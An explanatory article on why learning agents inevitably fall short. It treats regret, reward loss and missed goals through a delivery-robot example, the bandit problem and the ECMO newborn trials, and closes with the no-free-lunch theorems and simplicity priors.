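# Limits of learning agents and the frustration that follows: scarce data, unpredictability, uncontrollability and finite computation

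## Agents, goals and three ways of falling short

A learning agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and changes how it acts based on what it observes. Animals, people, and many robots and programs are learning agents. Researchers study them mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning from rewards, though statistics, control theory and psychology also study them in their own ways. Every real agent has limited data to learn from and a limited brain or computer to learn with. In *Painful intelligence*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen (2022) argues that these limits make frustration inevitable, because the world is too complex for such an agent to get everything it wants.

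The claim that an agent's limitations make failure inevitable is obviously true in a weak sense. How informative it is depends on what counts as failing, which limitation causes the failure, and what "inevitable" means.

### A delivery robot in an unfamiliar town

Suppose a delivery robot starts work in a town it has no records of. Each morning it carries one parcel from the depot to the town hall, either over the bridge or through the market. The robot is an *agent* because it makes observations (position, traffic, time of arrival), chooses actions, and has goals or rewards to judge the results by. A *reward* is a number that scores how good an outcome is for the agent, in this case 1 for a parcel that arrives before the counter closes and 0 for a late one. Reaching a goal can be treated as a special case in which the agent gets a single reward at the end.

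The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far. *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on repeated choice between uncertain options, defines a policy as a map from histories to actions. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is "try each route five times, then keep to the better one", though only the second one learns. A *learning algorithm* is formally much the same. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it as a map from histories of observations to probabilities over actions. In practice, people tend to say "learning algorithm" for a rule that should work in many towns and "policy" for the behaviour in one.

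Before its first trip the robot has only its *prior*, meaning what it assumes about the world before it sees data. It gives a 90% probability to the bridge being quicker, perhaps because bridges were quicker in other towns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for an agent capable of exact inference, the prior fully determines the optimal learning algorithm, including how much to explore. But the exact calculation is intractable in most problems of any size, and the robot is a *bounded agent*, one with finite memory, time and computing power. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts all the resources such an agent uses to read observations, choose what to compute, keep the results and update its beliefs. It contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment and whose definition ignores the resources needed to do so.

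### Regret, missed goals and reward loss

Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make. Its parcels arrive on time 90% of the time by the bridge and 60% by the market, independently from day to day.

*Regret* is the reward an agent lost compared with a stated rival, usually the best policy for someone who already knew the world. For a repeated choice like this one,

$$R_n = n\,\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\Big],$$

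where $n$ is the number of deliveries, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best route and $X_t$ is the reward on day $t$. Someone who knew the town would take the bridge every day and average 90 deliveries on time. If the robot spends 20 of its trips on the market while it learns, it averages 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 84, so its regret is 6. Both terms are averages, so an unlucky week does not count as regret.

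*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) finds that an agent which gives more weight to the future can collect more reward and still accumulate more regret, because the informed rival it is compared with also collects more. Slow thinking adds to regret when the rival has unlimited computing time, but it need not when the rival is the best program the same hardware could run, which is the standard in work on bounded optimality.

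A *missed goal* is simpler to state. Suppose the company wants at least 95 of the 100 parcels delivered on time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write the chance of success as

$$P(\tau \models \psi \mid \pi, s_0),$$

the probability that the course of events $\tau$ satisfies the goal $\psi$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from starting state $s_0$. Their optimal agent is whichever policy makes this probability largest, and nothing says the largest value is anywhere near 1. With the bridge every day, the chance of 95 or more on-time deliveries is about 6%. The best possible robot misses this target 94 times in 100. Richens and colleagues then allow for imperfect agents with a failure rate $\delta$, which requires the agent's chance of success to be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. A robot with $\delta = 0$ is faultless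 by this measure and still nearly always disappoints the company.

*Reward loss* compares the outcome with the agent's own forecast. Hyvärinen's chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* defines it as

$$\text{reward loss} = \max(0,\ \text{expected reward} - \text{obtained reward}),$$

where "expected" means the probability-weighted average. The related *reward prediction error* is obtained reward minus expected reward, and can have either sign. In full it also includes any change in predicted future reward:

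$$\text{RPE} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the predicted totals of future reward from the old and new states, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The extra terms matter when an agent's prospects worsen before any reward is due. In Hyvärinen's example, a cleaning robot finds the door to a dusty room locked. No reward was due yet, so there is no reward loss, but the predicted future reward drops and the RPE is negative.

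Any of the three failures can happen without the other two. Counting over the whole 100 deliveries:

- Regret alone: the robot never tries the bridge. It forecasts 60 on-time deliveries through the market and makes 60, and the company asked for 50. Its regret is 30, and nothing in its records would reveal this.
- A missed goal alone: the robot already knows the town, takes the bridge every day, forecasts 90 and makes 90. The company asked for 95.
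- Reward loss alone: the robot takes the bridge every day, forecasts 90, has a run of bad luck and makes 85. The company asked for 80. The reward loss is 5 and the regret is zero, since an informed driver would have made the same trips.

These cases keep the company's target separate from the reward, but the two can be the same. If the only reward is a single 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that gave the goal probability $p$ and missed it has a reward loss of exactly $p$, so it can miss without reward loss only if it had given the goal probability zero. Missing a target can also overlap with regret. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies agents whose task is to find an option that clears a satisfaction level, but scores them by regret. The two standards coincide when only the best option clears the level.

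Reward loss also depends on the period over which it is measured. In the missed-goal case above, the robot's reward loss for the season was zero. Measured trip by trip, it was 9, because the robot forecast 0.9 each morning and fell short by that amount on each of the ten late parcels. The 90 punctual parcels each exceeded the forecast by 0.1, so the prediction errors cancel, but reward loss includes only the shortfalls. This robot was *calibrated*, meaning its stated probabilities matched the frequencies, and it had no regret. So even perfect knowledge of the odds does not eliminate reward loss while the outcomes are uncertain.

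*Frustration* here means an agent's failure to reach a goal or get a reward it wanted or expected. It includes both missed goals and reward loss, which Hyvärinen's chapter *Summarizing the mechanisms of suffering* distinguishes as violated desires and violated expectations. It excludes regret, which an agent may never discover. This definition leaves open whether the agent feels anything.

### Four limits

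Scarce data is the limit that most obviously eases with time. After ten trips over the bridge, the robot's estimate of the 90% figure is typically off by nine or ten percentage points. After 10,000 trips, the typical error is about 0.3 points. More trips never make the robot completely certain. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an agent that must be certain its option clears a threshold accumulates regret indefinitely, though ever more slowly, while one that requires only 95% confidence can reach it in finite time.

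Richens and colleagues supply a more direct link from poor knowledge to failed goals. They prove that if an agent keeps its failure rate below $\delta$ on every goal of up to $n$ successive steps, then an observer can recover the probabilities governing its world from its policy alone, each with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability in question. For $P = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ that comes to 4.5 percentage points. Turn the theorem around and a robot whose policy encodes a rougher picture than this must fall short on at least one of those goals. This is a real guarantee of failure from ignorance, though only relative to the best achievable chance, and it assumes a finite, unchanging, fully visible world in which every state is reachable from every other.

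Unpredictability is different because more data may not help. After 10,000 trips, the robot knows the odds on the bridge almost exactly but still cannot predict whether tomorrow's parcel will be late. This is *irreducible uncertainty*, the part of an outcome that the agent could not predict even with all the further data and computation available to it. Confusing it with ignorance causes practical problems. Murphy describes one, the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for being surprised gets stuck watching something random because the surprises never run out. One remedy is to reward only the gap between the agent's model and the truth, which closes as the agent learns.

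The words "available to the agent" matter in that definition. A traffic light might follow a sequence that a short program generates from a hidden starting number. The light is random to a robot that lacks the computing time to work out the number, but predictable to a fast enough computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the information in data into structure and randomness for an observer with a given amount of computation, and the split changes with that amount. So unpredictability and finite computation are distinct but not always separable in practice.

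Uncontrollability means that no action open to the agent reliably brings about the outcome it wants. For example, a drawbridge that lifts at noon every day is perfectly predictable, but the robot cannot stop it from lifting. Hyvärinen's chapter *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* argues that even a perfectly predicted world could be uncontrollable, because the agent has limited physical powers and a limited ability to compute a plan. The chapter also claims that unpredictability necessarily leads to uncontrollability. This seems too strong, because a robot that cannot forecast rain can still keep its parcels dry in a waterproof box. To control an outcome, an agent must predict how its actions will affect that outcome, which may be much easier than predicting the weather.

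An agent with complete information can still fail because its computation is finite. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but perfect play is out of reach. In *Frustration due to failed plan*, Hyvärinen calculates that a maze with two choices at every junction has more than a billion routes after 30 junctions. The number of routes alone doesn't make the problem hard, because standard algorithms can find the shortest route across a known map without listing the alternatives. It is harder for a robot to choose the best order for delivering 30 parcels to 30 addresses. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ possible orders, and no known method finds the shortest round quickly for every town.

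In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that no agent can grow large enough to match the capacity of its environment. They model the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life. This limit does not mean the agent must fail at any particular goal. A robot that only has to reach the town hall, for example, does not need a model of the whole world. They also find that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but that result concerns an objective they call interactivity, which favours behaviour that keeps growing more complex while staying predictable from past experience.

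### Worst case, average case and probability one

Now suppose the robot could be in either of two towns. In Goodbridge, the odds are the same as before. In Badbridge, the bridge jams constantly, so a parcel sent over it has only a 30% chance of arriving on time, compared with 60% by the market route.

A *worst-case guarantee* holds even in the least favourable world of a given class. "Always take the bridge" has zero regret in Goodbridge and 30 in Badbridge, so its worst-case regret is 30. A cautious policy uses the bridge for ten days, then keeps using it if at least seven parcels arrived on time and otherwise switches to the market for good. Its regret is about 0.3 in Goodbridge and 3.3 in Badbridge, so its worst-case regret is only about 3.3. However, a worst-case guarantee does not account for how common the bad worlds are.

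An average-case statement weights the worlds by a prior, which can reverse the ranking of policies. If 99% of towns are like Goodbridge, "always take the bridge" has an average regret of 0.30 and the cautious policy about 0.37. Testing the bridge now adds more regret than it prevents, because ten days of bad luck occasionally lead the robot to abandon a good route. This ranking is only as reliable as the 99% estimate. A proof that every learner must do badly in the worst case does not rule out a learner that does very well in nearly all the worlds it will meet.

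A probability-one statement means that something happens except in a set of cases whose total probability is zero. If every trip has a 10% chance of being late, a robot that works forever will, with probability one, be late at some point. Over 100 trips the chance is already 99.997%. But the theorem doesn't specify when the first late trip will happen. It also applies to a robot that is late once in a million trips, which at one trip a day would run for about 2,700 years on average before its first failure.

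A guarantee that an agent will eventually fail also requires the risk of failure to persist, or at least to shrink slowly enough, as the agent learns. If a robot learns so well that its chance of being late halves with every trip, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never being late, even if it works forever. Ignorance at the start is therefore not enough to guarantee failure.

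## Choosing between two treatments with few patients

Suppose an agent must choose repeatedly between two options without knowing which is better. It can find out only by trying them, so some of its tries go to the worse one. When the options are medical treatments, each of those tries is a patient who gets the worse treatment. Mathematicians have worked out how much reward a learner must lose over a long run of choices because data are scarce. Three trials of a treatment for newborns show the loss over a short run.

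### Three trials of ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a simplified heart-lung machine. It draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which gives the lungs time to recover. In the late 1970s doctors began using it on newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs. By 1985 several hospitals had reported survival rates of 80% or more among infants whose chance of surviving on conventional ventilator treatment they had put at only about 20%. But Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, points out that these studies had no comparison group from the same period. The hospitals also had not published the data behind the 20% figure.

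Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a proper comparison but did not want to keep giving half the infants a treatment that looked much worse. They chose a rule called "randomised play-the-winner". An urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each new infant, the doctors draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment. They planned for ten infants, having calculated that ten would be enough to identify the better treatment at least 95% of the time if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points or more.

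The first infant was randomly assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment, which had a one-in-three chance, and died. The next eight were all assigned to ECMO and survived. Two more infants, treated after the planned ten, also received ECMO and survived. *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* (1985) therefore compares eleven infants who received ECMO and survived with one who received conventional treatment and died, and concludes that ECMO improves survival.

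This result persuaded few sceptics, although the urn had worked as Bartlett's group intended. Suppose ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails. Every infant then adds an ECMO ball, so a ten-infant trial gives conventional treatment to only two infants on average, and to one or none in 36% of trials. A better new treatment therefore leaves such a trial with less evidence about the old one. In the actual trial, the only infant on conventional treatment was also the sickest in the study, and doctors elsewhere had just reported that all 15 infants survived on a modified form of ventilation.

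The conclusion also depends heavily on prior assumptions. Pawel and Held (2025) reanalysed the twelve cases in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*. They found that the probability that ECMO is better is 0.99 if one rules out beforehand that the treatments are equally effective, but 0.86 if one gives that possibility a 50% chance.

Ware was the statistician for a second trial, in Boston, which Pearl O'Rourke and colleagues reported in 1989. In the first stage, the doctors assigned infants at random in blocks of four, so that the groups stayed nearly equal in size. Once four infants in either group had died, randomisation would stop and all later infants would get the other treatment. It stopped after four of the ten infants on conventional treatment had died and none of the nine on ECMO had. In the second stage, 19 of 20 infants survived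 on ECMO.

Even this did not settle the matter. The first stage narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the second had no comparison group. Some of Ware's colleagues thought that randomisation should have continued. The statistician Donald Berry, in a comment printed with Ware's article, argued that the earlier evidence was already ample and that assigning anyone in Boston to conventional treatment was unethical.

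Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. British doctors therefore ran a much larger trial with conventional randomisation between 1993 and 1995. They assigned 185 infants from 55 hospitals to referral to one of five ECMO centres or to continued conventional treatment. According to *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), 30 of the 93 infants in the ECMO group died, compared with 54 of the 92 others. The organisers stopped the trial early because the advantage of ECMO was clear.

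| Trial | Assignment rule | Deaths, ECMO | Deaths, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Urn that favours the treatment with better results | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989, first stage | Random, until four deaths in one group | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, 1989, second stage | ECMO for everyone | 1 of 20 | none assigned |
| UK, 1996 | Random, with fixed odds | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

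*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002) combined these trials with a fourth, small trial from Syracuse, New York. All four favoured ECMO, but the UK trial almost entirely determined the estimated size of the benefit.

Reaching that certainty meant not referring some infants for ECMO. If the death rates in the UK trial were the true ones, referring all 185 infants would have led to about 24 fewer deaths. This difference is the trial's regret.

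### The two-armed bandit

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, stated the underlying problem with two coins. A player gets a fixed number of tosses, picks which coin to use before each one, and wins a dollar for each head. The coins may be biased, but the player doesn't know how. Statisticians now call this a *two-armed bandit*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each toss gives information only about the coin, or arm, that the player picked.

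Play-the-winner without the urn is a simple rule: stay with an arm after a success and switch after a failure. Suppose arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 50%. By Robbins's formula, the rule's long-run success rate is 55.6%, so over 10,000 choices it produces about 444 fewer successes than always choosing A. Choosing at random would produce 500 fewer. The rule does so badly because it uses only the last result, so more experience doesn't improve it.

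Robbins also showed that a player with a longer memory can do far better. For example, the player could try A on tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, try B on tosses 2, 20, 200 and so on, and otherwise use whichever coin has the better average so far. The forced tries never stop, so the player eventually corrects any early mistake. Because they also become a vanishing share of all tosses, the average loss per toss approaches zero.

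Total loss can keep growing while the average loss shrinks. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, showed how slowly the total can grow.

### Why a good learner must keep trying the worse arm

Their proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. In the second, A is unchanged but B succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. Results from A look the same in both worlds, so the only way to tell the worlds apart is to try B.

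Suppose the learner has tried B 20 times and seen ten successes. The probability of exactly that result is 17.6% if B's true success rate is 50%, and 11.7% if it is 60%. A learner that gave up on B after this result would be right if the rate were 50%, but it would often make the same decision if the rate were 60%, and would then choose the worse treatment from then on.

More tries of B reduce this risk. If the first world is the true one, each try multiplies the odds against the second world by about $e^{0.0204}$ on average. So if the learner abandons B after $m$ disappointing tries, the chance that it would do the same in the second world is very roughly $e^{-0.0204m}$. With 10,000 choices to make and $m = 200$, that chance is about 1.7%. Because the mistake would make nearly all the remaining choices wrong, this leads to about 170 wrong choices on average. To reduce that to about one,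 the learner needs $m \approx 450$. A learner with more choices ahead has to be more certain before it gives up on B.

For two arms with yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\ln n}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu^*-\mu}{I(\mu,\mu^*)},$$

where $R_n$ is the regret after $n$ choices, $\mu^*$ and $\mu$ are the success rates of the better and worse arms, and

$$I(\mu,\mu^*)=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu^*}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu^*}.$$

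$I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much evidence one try of the worse arm gives, on average, that its rate is $\mu$ and not $\mu^*$.

The theorem covers only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$, even $n^{0.01}$, whatever the two rates are. Without this condition the theorem would be false, because "always choose A" has no regret when A is better.

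For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, $I$ is 0.0204. The learner therefore chooses the worse arm about $\ln n / 0.0204$ times, or roughly 450 times in 10,000 choices. Each of those choices loses 0.1 successes on average, so the regret is about 45 successes.

Scarce data causes only a small part of the agent's failures. Someone who knew the rates from the start would still fail 4,000 times in 10,000 choices, because even the better arm fails 40% of the time. Scarce data adds only about 45 failures to that. This regret never stops growing, but its share of the failures shrinks with time. After a million choices it is about 68, or less than one failure per 10,000 choices.

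Lai and Robbins also showed that the bound can be reached. Their policy computes the highest success rate that is still plausible for each arm given its results so far. It mostly uses the arm with the best record, but returns to the other whenever that arm's highest plausible rate reaches the leader's average. The required confidence rises as more choices are made, which raises the highest plausible rate of an unused arm until the policy tries it again.

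### Short runs and small differences

The bound is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of choices goes to infinity. It doesn't rule out a policy choosing the worse arm fewer than 450 times in the first 10,000 choices. For very short runs, the formula can give impossible results. With 12 patients and rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it gives 122 patients on the worse treatment.

Guarantees for a fixed number of choices exist, but the simple ones are loose. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves an upper limit on the regret of a policy much like Lai and Robbins's. In the example, this limit is about 410 at best, nine times the asymptotic figure. Later work narrowed this gap, and *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives finite-time guarantees whose leading constant matches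 the lower bound.

A rule that performs well in the long run can still do badly in a small trial. Thompson sampling, which gives each patient a treatment with probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one, attains the Lai–Robbins bound. Yet Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, cite simulations of trials with up to 200 patients in which it had as much as a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. If the better treatment has poor early results by chance, the rule can assign too few patients to it, and the trial may end before the rule recovers.

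How much data a learner needs depends mostly on how far apart the arms are. After $m$ tries, the typical error in an estimated success rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{m}$ when the rate is near one half. To detect a gap half as large, the learner needs an error half as large, and that takes four times as many tries. The divergence $I$ behaves the same way, since for small gaps it is roughly proportional to the gap squared. Applying the formula to 10,000 choices gives:

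| Success rates | Choices of the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 (early hopes for ECMO) | 11 | 7 |
| 0.68 and 0.41 (survival in the UK trial) | 63 | 17 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 451 | 45 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1,833 | 92 |

Halving the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the number of worse choices but only doubles the regret, because each worse choice now loses half as many successes on average. But regret can't keep growing as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 46,000 worse choices out of 10,000, which is impossible, and a learner that always chose the worse arm would lose only 100 successes. Regret is largest when the gap is just too small to detect reliably in the time available. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives a worst-case regret that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ choices. This is much faster than logarithmic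 growth, because the gap that produces the most regret changes with the number of choices.

### Who bears the cost

The two-armed bandit is a forgiving problem. A bad choice costs one reward and leaves the next choice exactly as it was, so a learner with a long future can spread its early losses over thousands of later successes. (Exploration that can destroy the agent is a different problem.)

In medical trials, some patients bear the loss and later patients receive the benefit. The 92 British infants on conventional treatment gained nothing from the trial's result. Across all patients, the trial makes up for its about 24 extra deaths once its result has led doctors to refer another 92 infants who would otherwise have had conventional treatment. That happens quickly for a common condition, but a rare one may have too few later patients to justify much exploration.

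Treating the patients in a trial well also conflicts with producing evidence that convinces people outside it. A policy that keeps regret low collects very little data on the worse arm, which is why the Michigan doctors had only one infant on conventional treatment. In Pawel and Held's simulations, more patients did well when a rule steered them more strongly towards the apparently better treatment, but the final estimates often became less reliable. Robertson and colleagues write that the controversy over the ECMO trials largely kept such rules out of clinical practice for the next 20 years. Such rules have since returned, for instance in the cancer trial I-SPY 2 and in REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial adapted for COVID-19.

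### Whether a good prior removes the cost

Real learners rarely start from nothing, and a good prior makes some of this exploration unnecessary. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) works out an optimal design for a trial like the first ECMO one, using a prior in which conventional treatment has an expected survival rate of 20%. If the true survival rates are 80% with ECMO and 20% with conventional treatment, the trial stops after a median of two patients per group, and there is an 83% chance that ECMO is declared superior.

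As with the delivery robot's two towns, the prior helps only if it is right. In the earlier example, with arms at rates of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent so confident in A that it never tries B loses nothing over 10,000 choices if A is the better arm, but 1,000 successes if B is. A learner that explores loses about 45 in either case, if the asymptotic figure is roughly correct for this many choices. The confident agent therefore loses fewer successes on average only if B is better in fewer than 4.5% of such problems. A more sensible Bayesian would try B a few times before dropping it, but would face a milder version of the same tradeoff.

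The confident agent gets below Lai and Robbins's bound without contradicting it, because the bound applies only to agents that do well on every problem. The confident agent gives up that condition, much as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. A prior that leaves every success rate open doesn't help much in the long run either. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai showed that policies based on each treatment's highest plausible success rate are asymptotically optimal both on each problem and on average over a prior, so an ideal Bayesian has to explore too.

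Some kinds of knowledge would keep the number of patients given the worse treatment from growing indefinitely. If the agent knew that no treatment could succeed more than 60% of the time, it could eventually tell from A's results alone that A had reached that limit, and it would have no reason to go back to B. Lai and Robbins rule this out by assuming that a slightly better treatment is always possible. That seems the right assumption for medicine, where nobody knows the best achievable survival rate in advance.

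The ECMO doctors correctly expected ECMO to be the better treatment but overestimated its advantage. The Boston group expected 80% of infants on conventional treatment to die, partly because 11 of 13 similar infants had died at their hospitals in 1982 and 1983. Ware admits that they found those 13 by searching their records for a subgroup with high mortality. At an 80% death rate, the fourth death on conventional treatment would have come after five infants on average. Only four of ten died, so the first stage assigned twice as many infants to the worse treatment as its designers had reason to expect.

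## Predicting cases never seen before

An agent that is unsure about a treatment or a route can try it again, but it often has to judge a case it has never met, using only its records of other cases. Researchers call this *supervised learning* when the records include the right answers. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that the records alone never favour one answer over another for a new case, so any reason to prefer one must come from an assumption the agent adds.

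### Eight kinds of morning

Suppose the delivery robot wants to predict whether the bridge will jam. Each morning it notes whether it is raining, whether there is a market and whether the schools are open, which makes eight possible kinds of morning. To keep chance out of the example, suppose the kind of morning fully determines whether the bridge jams. The robot has seen five of the eight kinds:

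| Rain | Market | School | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | unseen |
| yes | yes | no | unseen |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen |

Each of the three unseen rows could be yes or no, so there are eight ways to complete the table, and all eight fit the robot's five observations. The obvious guess, that the bridge jams on market days, gives one of the eight, predicting "no, yes, yes" for the unseen rows.

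| What actually happens in the unseen rows | Correct predictions out of 3 |
|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 |
| no, no, yes | 2 |
| no, yes, no | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 3 |
| yes, no, no | 0 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes | 2 |

The correct predictions add up to 12 across the eight completions, an average of 1.5 out of 3. The market rule, its exact opposite and any other set of predictions all have this average, because any prediction for a given row is right in exactly four of them.

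In one completion, "yes, no, no", the market rule gets every prediction wrong. In that case the bridge jams on dry market days and on wet school days without a market. That would be odd, but none of the five observations contradicts it. If the robot tossed a coin for each prediction, it would get 1.5 right on average in every completion, but no method can average more than 1.5 in all of them.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents a similar table about whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, with six of the eight kinds of bowl already tried.

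### The average-case and worst-case theorems

David Wolpert proved the general version in the 1990s. Take any learning algorithm $A$ for yes/no labels and any set of training inputs that leaves some inputs out. If $f$ is the true labelling and $U$ gives every possible labelling the same weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen inputs}\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms, even seemingly absurd ones, are equivalent on average. Cross-validation tests several methods on held-back data and keeps the one that did best. By Wolpert's average, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that did worst.

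The theorem concerns only how well the learner predicts labels for inputs it has not seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this restriction to studying only search methods that never revisit a point they have already sampled. The theorem also assumes the uniform weighting, which amounts to treating each unseen label as a separate toss of a fair coin.

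Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a worst-case version that needs no weighting of worlds. For any learner, if the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a world in which some rule labels every input correctly but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, has an error rate of at least 1/8.

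The proof builds the bad world as follows:

- Choose $2m$ inputs, make them equally likely and ignore the rest. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of them unseen.
- Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and so on at least a quarter of all $2m$.
- At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. In that world the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.
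- An error rate that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must reach 1/8 at least one time in seven.

The exact constants don't matter much. If there are at least ten times as many inputs as training examples, a similar argument gives an expected error of at least 45%. The theorem doesn't cover the robot's table, since five is more than half of eight. Hirata (2025) formalised the textbook theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof.

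The textbook version counts errors over all inputs, including those in the training set, and assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. The bad world depends on both the learner and $m$. Only $2m$ inputs ever occur in it, so a learner that memorises answers would master it given enough examples. But for that larger number of examples there may be another, larger bad world, and there always is one if there are infinitely many possible inputs. In each of these worlds, a different learner that assumed the right rule from the start would succeed.

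### Hume's problem of induction

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic doesn't justify it, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. Past success doesn't either, because using it as evidence about the future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems correspond to the part of this argument about logic, since the theorems show that a learner can do badly without contradiction.

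The circularity has a mathematical counterpart. The robot's designer might defend the market rule by pointing out that markets caused the jams in every previous town. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that learning from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. A town has $2^8 = 256$ possible complete tables. However many towns the robot has seen, all 256 remain possible for the next one, and counting the possibilities gives no reason to favour any of them.

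Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same argument to evolution. They imagine a population of creatures that are each born with a fixed rule for answering questions and die if they answer wrong. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a useful bias that some of the population already has, but it can't create one when all rules start out equally common.

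### Simplicity as a prior

Most critics object to the uniform weighting. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this weighting, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform weighting assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert had defended the weighting as the average over all possible priors, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average weights the priors uniformly, also without explanation.

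An uneven weighting of worlds helps only if it favours those in which the seen cases are informative about the unseen ones. Some uneven weightings are symmetrical enough that all algorithms still tie, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version of the textbook theorem for uneven distributions.

Lattimore and Hutter propose favouring simple worlds. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string. A million 1s in a row has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs one about a million bits long. Their prior gives a string a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, so ten extra bits of program reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

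They prove that some algorithm does better than chance under this prior. The proof uses an algorithm that predicts 1 for all remaining labels if every label so far has been 1, and otherwise makes guesses that are no worse than chance. They call this result "extremely weak".

They get a much better guarantee for a classifier that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the true rule has complexity $K$ and the learner sees a small random fraction $\theta$ of $n$ inputs, its error rate on the others is at most roughly

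$$\frac{2K}{n\theta}.$$

For a 100-bit rule and a million inputs, 1% of them labelled, that is 2%, but this approximation leaves out constants that could add several percentage points.

The training data must also be varied enough, or a learner that prefers simple rules can fail completely, even in a very simple world. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, from 0000 to 0111, sees only the label 0. The simplest rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining numbers.

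No computer can run this classifier exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which is a deeper problem. A language with a short word for "dry market days and wet school days without a market" would make the robot's odd rule as simple as the market rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore treats the choice of language as part of the learner's bias. The differences between natural programming languages matter less for large problems, but they can decide the answer for a table with eight rows.

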